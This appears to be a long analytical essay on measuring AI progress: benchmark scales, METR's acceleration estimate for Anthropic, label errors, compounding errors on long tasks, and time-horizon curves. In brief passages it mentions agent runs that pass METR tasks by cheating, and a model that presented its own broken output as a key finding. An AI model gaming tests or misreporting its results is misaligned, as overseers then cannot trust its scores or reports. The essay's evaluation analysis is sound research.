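The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said this might be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this judgement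 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Some coverage omitted the qualification about well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

The number also matters for policy. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that it already has. The estimate is 1.9 and the threshold is 2, so the choice of scale could determine whether the estimate reaches the threshold.

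### How the scale changes the speed-up

Suppose a company releases three models a year apart, with abilities of 0, 1 and 3 units. Ability rises by one unit in the first year and two in the second, so the rate of progress doubles. Each row of the table shows the same three models on a different scale.

| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | Second-year gain ÷ first-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
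| Ability | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Success rate on an easy test (difficulty 0) | 50% | 73% | 95% | 1.0 |
| Success rate on a hard test (difficulty 3) | 4.7% | 11.9% | 50% | 5.3 |
| Odds of success on the easy test | 1 | 2.7 | 20.1 | 10.1 |

All four scales rank the models in the same order, but the progress they show ranges from steady to a tenfold speed-up. We cannot tell from the data which scale is right unless something other than the models' order fixes the size of a unit.

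In item response theory, the distances between models on the ability scale depend on the assumed shape of the curve linking ability to scores. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The straight line fitted the benchmark scores about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. Analysts can drop the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, but then the results determine only the order of the models.

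Lewis thinks a different curve could change the gaps between particular models but would not transform the ECI's overall picture. Lewis is more concerned about changes in the benchmarks. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, as developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The index may have started rising faster partly because it began to measure more of what these models do best. As evidence, Lewis finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, since steeper slopes would also be consistent with a real acceleration that the index measured correctly.

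Published estimates of the 2024 speed-up depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it at 90% on the ECI, starting in April 2024, and 40% on METR's time horizons, starting that October. Another Epoch AI analysis compares reasoning models with other models instead of comparing periods, and finds that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others, a ratio of 2.3. WeirdML, which Lewis describes as a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration.

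Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. This lag is a safer measurement than a difference in scores, because it would be the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. The claim that Anthropic made two years of progress in one does depend on the scale, because it compares the size of two gaps.

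A bend in the scale could make a steady trend look like the 1.9-fold speed-up in METR's result, but only if the index exaggerated gains among recent models by almost a factor of two relative to gains among older ones. A distortion tied to the score would also affect other developers' models as they passed the same scores. After METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared OpenAI and Anthropic on the public ECI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, with no sign of an earlier break for Anthropic. If the scale were responsible, the two companies' trends should bend at similar scores, which could be checked using the public data.

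nostalgebraist suspects a real but less novel cause, that Anthropic gained late from the same training methods that had sped up OpenAI. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, perhaps 80%, though EconoTimes reports that it had no decisive evidence. The index cannot distinguish between these causes, even if its units are perfect.

### The debate over the vertical axis

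Lizka (2026) made a similar complaint before Lewis, in a shorter essay called *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*. It argues that most benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks and that their scores have no natural unit. FrontierMath, for example, has 300 difficult mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points might mean that a model has become much better at mathematics, or that it has learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. Scores can still rank models loosely and show when they reach a milestone, but Lizka advises against drawing conclusions from the shape of a curve.

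Lizka thinks combining benchmarks may not help much, because their designers share the same habits and incentives. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend might amount to three independent pieces of evidence. Lizka is more comfortable with quantities that mean something outside the test, such as an agent's profits or the time people save by using AI, and counts METR's time horizons among them.

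Lewis goes further and rejects time horizons as a measure of capability too. Measuring ability takes two steps, from the test score to whatever the test measures, and from there to what people care about. Ranking models requires only a loose connection at each step, but comparing the sizes of the gaps between them requires an almost exact one. Sprint times measure speed well, but a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Even a perfect set of benchmarks, all with the same slope, would measure only how well models answer benchmark questions.

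Lewis concedes that intuition rules out some scales. Hardly anyone would accept the 250th power of the ECI as a measure of capability, so people must know something about the size of gaps in capability. Lewis thinks this knowledge is too vague to support claims about acceleration, and recommends asking specific questions that have concrete indicators, such as the number of security incidents. Lewis considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI progress as a whole.

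One answer to the critics is that a fitted scale is useful if it predicts results on other tests. In a reply to Lizka's essay, Clara Torres Latorre compares such a scale to an IQ test and ordinary benchmarks to school exams, and says the fitted scale has "more predictive power". This claim has some support. Lewis reports that the logarithm of METR's time horizon correlates fairly well with the ECI, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* uses Anthropic's index to forecast time horizons that METR has not yet published.

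Prediction is a good reason to use an index, but an index that predicts well can still have units of arbitrary size. Suppose that each extra unit of ability doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete. We could switch to a new scale on which the score doubles with each of the old units. Task length would then be proportional to the score, and the forecasts would be the same, but progress that was steady on the old scale would be exponential on the new one. Either scale therefore works for predicting whether the next model will pass a particular test, but anyone who claims that progress has doubled in speed has to defend their choice of scale, because the claim depends on it.

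### Noise near 0% and 100%

Log-odds magnify small differences near the ends of the scale, including those due to chance. For a test with independent tasks, the standard error of the log-odds is approximately:

1 ÷ √(number of tasks × success rate × error rate)

On 500 tasks, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.09 at a success rate of 50% and 0.45 at 99%. One more failure lowers the log-odds by less than 0.01 for a system that passes about half the tasks, but by about 0.7 for a system that had failed only one.

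A perfect score has no finite log-odds because the calculation would divide by zero. An analyst can still put an upper bound on the error rate, but to get a single log-odds value they have to replace 100% with something slightly lower. Using 99.9% gives log-odds of 6.91, and using 99.99% gives 9.21. The choice changes the result by about as much as the gap between versions C and D.

The same problem can affect an index. Epoch recently changed the ECI to a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each quantity and uses the data to narrow it. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new version depends on how Epoch adjusts perfect scores.

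Anthropic's index is vulnerable to these problems because METR found the company's benchmarks increasingly saturated, meaning its models already score close to the maximum, according to Bot Mutiny. The set of benchmarks also changes. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that all the scores on the new chart had shifted slightly.

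### Label errors

A label error is a test item with a wrong answer key or faulty grading, so that a correct response counts as a failure or the reverse. If a share m of the items have such errors, and each error reverses the result:

measured error rate = true error rate × (1 − m) + true success rate × m

Suppose 2% of the items are mislabelled. Version D, with a true error rate of 0.1%, has a measured rate of 0.1% × 0.98 + 99.9% × 0.02, or about 2.1%. Version C's true rate of 1% becomes about 3.0%. Version C's true error rate is ten times version D's, but its measured rate is only 1.4 times as high. The gap in log-odds shrinks from 2.31 to 0.35.

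The same label errors hardly affect a comparison between weaker systems. True error rates of 50% and 40% become measured rates of 50% and 40.4%. A benchmark that was good enough to track early models can therefore become useless for comparing the best ones.

Correcting for label errors afterwards requires a precise estimate of how common they are. A measured error rate of 2.1% implies a true rate of about 0.1% if 2% of the items are mislabelled, but about 0.6% if only 1.5% are. Setting the maximum possible score below 100%, as in Epoch's adjustment, requires the same precision. A raw score of 96% has adjusted log-odds of 3.87 if the maximum is 98%, and 4.56 if it is 97%.

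Checking the failed items by hand works better. On 1,000 items, version C would fail about 30 and version D about 21, and both would fail nearly all of the 20 mislabelled items. Reviewing these failures would uncover most of the label errors, but not the items where faulty grading passed a wrong answer.

For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording. Leading models of the time still failed some of the cleaned questions, including simple mathematical word problems. Label errors had hidden these failures, because the last few percent of errors on an old benchmark are easy to blame on faulty questions.

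Benchmarks for agents can have many more errors, since each task needs a working environment and a set of rules as well as an answer. In τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors. If each error made a correct solution count as a failure, a perfect agent would score 52% on these tasks. Some faults raise scores instead. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes on some tasks.

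Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* also discusses faulty benchmarks, and outside audits have begun. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 that Epoch would review the quality of AI benchmarks. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart reported that, in a new batch, Epoch had rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information was available.

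## Tasks with many steps and all-or-nothing scoring

The last few percentage points on a benchmark are hard to measure but matter a great deal for long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will fail more often than not on a task that needs 100 correct steps in a row. Most benchmarks for agents score only the final result, so a single uncorrected mistake can make the whole trial a failure.

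### How errors compound

Suppose that a task has n steps, that the system completes each step with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that any error ruins the task. The probabilities then multiply:

success rate on the whole task = p^n

At 99% per step, a system completes 90% of 10-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. To find how long a chain of steps the system can complete at a chosen success rate s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

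chain length = ln s ÷ ln p

For a success rate of 50% on the whole chain, ln s is −0.693. At a success rate of 99% per step, ln p is −0.01005, and dividing ln s by ln p gives a chain of 69 steps. The table shows chain lengths to the nearest whole step and includes the success rates of versions A to D from the running example, applied to single steps.

| Success rate per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Chain length at 50% success | Chain length at 90% success |
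|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 | 2 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 | 105 |

Halving the error rate per step about doubles the chain length, meaning the number of steps a system can complete with a 50% chance of success. Going from 98% to 99% success per step, for example, extends the chain from 34 steps to 69. When errors are rare, ln p, where p is the success rate per step, is very close to minus the error rate, so the chain length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the chain about ten times as long. Relative error reduction is therefore the natural measure of progress for someone who wants a system to do longer tasks.

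Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short tasks understate progress. A system needs a success rate of 91.7% per step to complete 8 steps half the time, 95.8% for 16 steps, 97.9% for 32 and 98.9% for 64. Each doubling in length requires about half the gain in step accuracy that the previous one did, so a chart of step accuracy flattens even while task length grows exponentially at a steady rate. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, drew a gloomier conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Both conclusions follow from the formula, because the chance of success falls towards zero as tasks get longer if step accuracy stays fixed below 100%, but rises towards 100% for a task of any given length as step accuracy improves.

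### Sudden jumps in ability

Compounding can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. For example, a series of models might be tested on adding large numbers, where each answer has five digits and the grader accepts it only if all five are right.

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
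| 97% | 86% | 0.15 |

As the error rate falls, the average number of wrong digits falls in proportion, while the share of correct answers stays low at first and then climbs steeply. The climb is steeper for longer answers. With 20 digits, the same four models would score about 0%, 0.1%, 12% and 54%.

In the early 2020s, researchers reported many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly once language models reached a certain size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

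Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the scoring. They asked four models from the GPT-3 family, which had seemed to gain arithmetic suddenly, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, performance jumped at the largest model sizes for answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or substituted to turn the model's answer into the right one. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

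Part of the apparent jump came from small test sets. A model with 20% accuracy per digit gets a five-digit answer fully right about once in 3,125 attempts, so it usually scores zero on a test of 200 problems. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

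The researchers next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only when the output matches the target exactly, and the other only when the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The second rule can produce a jump even without a chain of steps, because the probability of the correct option may rise gradually before it overtakes the others. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the truth.

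In the last experiments, the researchers deliberately produced apparent jumps in ability in image models, where nobody had reported any. A family of small networks improved steadily at classifying handwritten characters, but the improvement looked abrupt when a trial counted as a success only if the network classified every image in a set correctly.

These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that all jumps are artefacts. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities. They also note that the best measure depends on what people want, and for many purposes people want the whole answer to be right. A payment with four of its five digits right is still wrong, so the rise from 17% to 59% in the table is a real change in usefulness to the recipient, however per-digit accuracy changed. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other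 scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Per-step scores are better for forecasting, while whole-task scores are better for judging what a system can do today. For a dangerous task, an evaluator needs both. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and any error stops it. A model with 90% reliability per step completes the attack 0.5% of the time, and one with 98% reliability completes it 36% of the time. A test that records only complete attacks would show almost no capability in the first model, but a test of single steps would show that its per-step reliability was already close to the second model's.

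### Whether steps fail independently

The formula assumes a constant error rate per step. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not explain failures. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

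All but the two smallest of the seven models in this experiment got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, the chance of an error-free run would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model sees. When they made every earlier answer correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that they have trouble with long inputs. The largest models stayed nearly perfect. But when the researchers inserted wrong answers, even the largest models made more errors, and their error rate rose with the number of wrong answers. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that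 a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Self-conditioning cannot by itself explain why error-free runs are so short, because under all-or-nothing scoring a run has already failed once it contains an error. The chance of completing a chain depends only on how reliable each step is when all earlier steps were correct. Self-conditioning matters when a system can still recover from an error or when partly correct work has value.

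The same researchers measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the error rate were constant, the first two results would imply success rates of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step. An ordinary benchmark of short questions could not distinguish two such models, even though one completes chains five times as long. Adding numbers is an artificial task, though, and a model can add them in any order, so these lengths do not carry over to office work or programming.

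Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine older models a total of 10,664 times on four artificial tasks of varying length. A geometric decline fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, performance held up and then fell sharply. In one task the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with chains of two and four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% with sixteen. If the error rate per link were constant, doubling the chain from eight links to sixteen would square the success rate, giving 76%. The published rates on this task are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per figure, but the gap between 76% and 13% is too large to be due to chance.

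Mittal also separated the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text. Shortening the history the model saw, a common way to save money, made performance decline faster with length. Presenting all the steps in one message did not significantly change the rate of decline. This suggests that the number of dependent steps did more harm than the length of the text, at least for these models.

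The formula can underestimate success on long tasks, for example when the success rate per step varies between tasks. Suppose that a system has a 99.9% success rate per step on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half, an average of about 95%. Using that average, the formula predicts that the system will complete 0.6% of 100-step tasks. It will actually complete about 45%, nearly all of them from the easier half. Mittal's projections probably show this effect. The mean success rate per step was 61%, which by the formula gives a 2% success rate for eight steps, but Mittal projects 42% for eight steps and 24% for a hundred. Such figures make sense only as averages over combinations that rarely fail and others that fail almost immediately.

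Correlated errors also make the success rate on long tasks higher than multiplying the per-step success rates would suggest. If a system fails 1% of steps, but all of its failures fall in the same 1% of runs, it completes 99% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if its errors were independent. The success rate is also higher if the system notices and fixes its mistakes. At 99% success per step, catching and fixing nine errors in ten cuts the effective error rate to 0.1% and raises the task length at which the system succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

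### Decline with length in different fields

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on more realistic work, in 23,392 runs. Its 396 tasks were split equally among three fields (software engineering, web research and document processing) and four lengths, from under five minutes to over two hours of a person's time. With standard agent software, the average rate of full success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60%, 51% and 52% on the three longer groups.

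The researchers also gave partial credit, dividing each task into three to six parts weighted by importance. In one programming task, finding the cause of a slow database query earned 25% of the credit, fixing it 35%, keeping the data intact 20% and passing the tests 20%.

| Field | Average partial credit, shortest tasks | Average partial credit, longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.44 |
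| Web research | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Scores halved in software engineering and barely moved in document processing, probably because the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from the agent, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. If errors compound over actions, the success rate per action is raised to a much higher power in the programming task. The same problem affects models of METR's data that assume a constant failure rate per minute of human work.

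Khanal and colleagues conclude that success rates fall faster than the geometric formula predicts, and attribute this to positively correlated errors. Their data do not clearly support the first claim. They treat the 30-to-120-minute tasks as four times as long as the shortest tasks, so a model's predicted success rate on them is its rate on the shortest tasks raised to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B had a success rate of 22%, below the predicted 33%, but DeepSeek V3 had 85%, above the predicted 74%, and eight of the ten models did better than predicted. On the 5-to-30-minute tasks, which they treat as twice as long as the shortest, about half the models did worse than predicted. The explanation is also doubtful because positive correlation raises the chance that every step succeeds if the average error rate stays the same. An error rate that rises during a run would better explain a faster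 decline.

They advise splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each, which they estimate would raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks from 80% to 93%. The benefit comes from checking the work at each boundary and repeating any part that failed. Without those checks, if a long task became four short ones that each succeeded 93% of the time, all four would succeed only about 75% of the time.

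### Partial credit

Partial credit removes most of the effect of compounding from a score. If a task has ten equally weighted requirements and a system has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, its average partial score is 90%, but it meets all ten only about 35% of the time. The partial score rises as the system gets better at meeting individual requirements, so it shows progress long before the system completes a whole task. But it can also make the system look much closer to usable than it is.

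Epoch AI has tested models on work that its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff graded each output against a rubric of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it.

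The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index.

The October leaders therefore score 65% with partial credit and zero with all-or-nothing scoring. The 65% shows that the models already do much of what Epoch asks of its staff. The zero means an employer still needs a person to review and correct everything. Neither figure measures how much work that takes. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may be meeting the easier requirements. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output so low that 22% of its test runs produced no answer, and then presented those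 failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. An error like this can make the rest of the work misleading, no matter how many other requirements the work meets.

The zero also depends partly on which tasks are in the test. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If testers remove tasks once a model can do them, the share of tasks completed will stay near zero however much the models improve.

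The Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, uses all-or-nothing scoring. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's, and a project counts as completed only if the AI's version is at least as good. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the test came out. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, although the newer models also had better agent software.

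This is a sixfold rise in successes and a 14% fall in failures. A much smaller improvement on each part could compound to produce this change. If every project had 20 independent requirements, the success rate per requirement would have risen from 83% to 91%, roughly halving the error rate. At 97% per requirement, the agent would complete 54% of the projects. Real projects are less uniform, but the calculation shows why a low all-or-nothing score can start to climb quickly.

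Which score matters more depends on whether the user can finish the job. A client who wants to use the result as delivered needs the all-or-nothing rate, but a professional who can find and fix the faults may save time with a system that never completes a project alone. The same holds for dangerous tasks. A model that reliably completes only eight of an attack's ten steps would score zero for complete attacks but could still be very useful to someone who could do the other two.

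## Time horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% success

Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer, so a benchmark score depends on the length of its tasks. METR instead fixes the success rate and reports a time horizon, the length of task at which a system reaches that rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, the rate someone may need before handing over work without checking it. Extrapolating the published horizons to 99% gives answers from seconds to minutes for the same system, depending on the formula.

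### From human timing to a fitted curve

METR's main suite consists of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score as passed or failed. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the first step is to time skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average and generally work from the same instructions as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long instead of two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI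 time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR could not get valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate for those.

Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and METR's staff look for runs that passed by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

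Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls with length. With a slope of 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable, after reducing the weight of tasks that belong to large groups of similar ones. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

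horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, and for 99% it is 1/99.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If repeated runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right probability for each task, a system's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual share is 83%. Much of the failure rate at a given length therefore comes from particular tasks that the agent cannot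 do.

### Two formulas for the 99% horizon

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon, as the number of radioactive atoms in a sample halves with each half-life:

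success rate = (1/2)^(t ÷ h)

In Ord's model, errors compound over minutes rather than steps. The horizon at success rate p is h × log₂(1/p), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times h, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times h. The model has no slope to fit, so a single measured horizon determines all the others.

METR's original paper from March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The ratio 15/59 is 0.254, which equals (1/4)^(1/β) when β is about 1.01. With that β, the logistic formula gives a 99% horizon of 59 × (1/99)^(1/1.01) minutes, or about 38 seconds. Ord's model gives 59 × 0.0145 minutes, or about 51 seconds. It also predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, not far from METR's 15.

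The agreement does not hold for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR estimates its time horizons at 11 hours 59 minutes for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80% success, which imply a slope of only 0.6.

| Success rate | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, logistic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, constant failure rate | Claude Opus 4.6, logistic | Claude Opus 4.6, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
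| 50% | 59 min | 59 min | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 15 min | 19 min | 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 9 min | 18 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 99% | 38 s | 51 s | 19 s | 10 min |
| 99.9% | 4 s | 5 s | 0.4 s | 1 min |

For Opus 4.6, the two formulas give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 33. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fits this system badly, overestimating its 80% horizon more than threefold. The logistic result is also hard to believe, because it implies that the system's 99% horizon is half that of its predecessor a year earlier, even though its 50% horizon is twelve times as long. METR changed its task suite and fitting method between the two measurements, which may account for some of the drop. The rest comes from the flatter slope, which depends heavily on a few failures on easy tasks.

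### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

METR says it stops at 80% because a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and time reliably. The result would also be more sensitive to broken tasks and to choices in the analysis.

Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, according to a note for METR on the method's limitations by one of the 2025 paper's main authors. Even then, a system with 99% success would be expected to fail only three tasks in each range. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set could miss the kind of problem that makes an agent fail in real use. The current suite runs from one-second tasks to tasks of less than 30 hours, a span of about 17 doublings. If each range were one doubling wide, covering the whole span would take about 5,000 tasks.

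Label errors would also have to affect far less than 1% of the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken and impossible to pass, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. By METR's estimates from before a correction in March 2026, the 50% horizon rose about 220-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, from four minutes to 14.5 hours, and the 80% horizon rose about 100-fold, from 37 seconds to 63 minutes. Over these 35 months, the 50% horizon doubled every 4.5 months on average, and the 80% horizon every 5.2 months.

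This is weaker support than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. METR's note describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought and not a fully independent estimate. An agent that gets better at the hardest tasks can even get a shorter 80% horizon, because the curve flattens to fit the new successes.

If every system had the same slope, the 99% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and would double at the same pace. The main issue is therefore whether slopes differ between systems, and METR's own tests suggest that METR measures these differences poorly.

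### How much depends on the curve

METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too flat, and the correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In March 2026, after the correction, METR examined its statistical choices by trying other curves and other ways of treating the data, mostly using Opus 4.6, whose results were close to the limit of what the task suite could measure.

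In one check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though better results ought to lengthen it.

The fall comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, and the fit is penalized heavily when an agent fails one. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the predicted chance of failure, so a failure adds 6.9 where the curve predicts 99.9% success, but 2.3 where it predicts 90%. Agents do occasionally fail very easy tasks, so the best fit is a flatter curve that predicts more failures there. Flattening the curve lowers the 80% horizon. It also stretches the curve at the other end, where few long tasks constrain it, and this raises the 50% horizon.

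The effect on a 99% horizon is much larger. The altered data imply a slope of roughly 0.9 and a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, twelve times the 19 seconds from the real data. METR did not change Opus 4.6's results on longer tasks.

METR also tried a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long components last before they break. Gus Hamilton had fitted this curve to METR's data earlier. It extends Ord's model by one parameter, k:

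success rate = (1/2)^((t ÷ h)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first. That could happen because agents tend to go wrong early, or because the tasks at each length mix easy and impossible ones. METR's results for Opus 4.6 imply a k of about 0.5.

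The next table gives the horizons for Opus 4.6 under several curves. The first two columns of horizons follow from METR's results, and the last comes from extending each curve to 99%.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with a slope for each system | 12.0 h | 70 min | 19 s |
| Logistic, with one slope for all systems | 8.4 h | 96 min | 2 min |
| Logistic, with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 h | 77 min | 11 s |
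| Weibull | 11.2 h | 68 min | 8 s |

The time horizons from these curves differ by a factor of 1.4 at both 50% and 80% success, but by about 16 at 99%. The curve in the third row is capped to allow for a small chance of failure even on trivial tasks, so it never reaches 99.9% success, however short the task.

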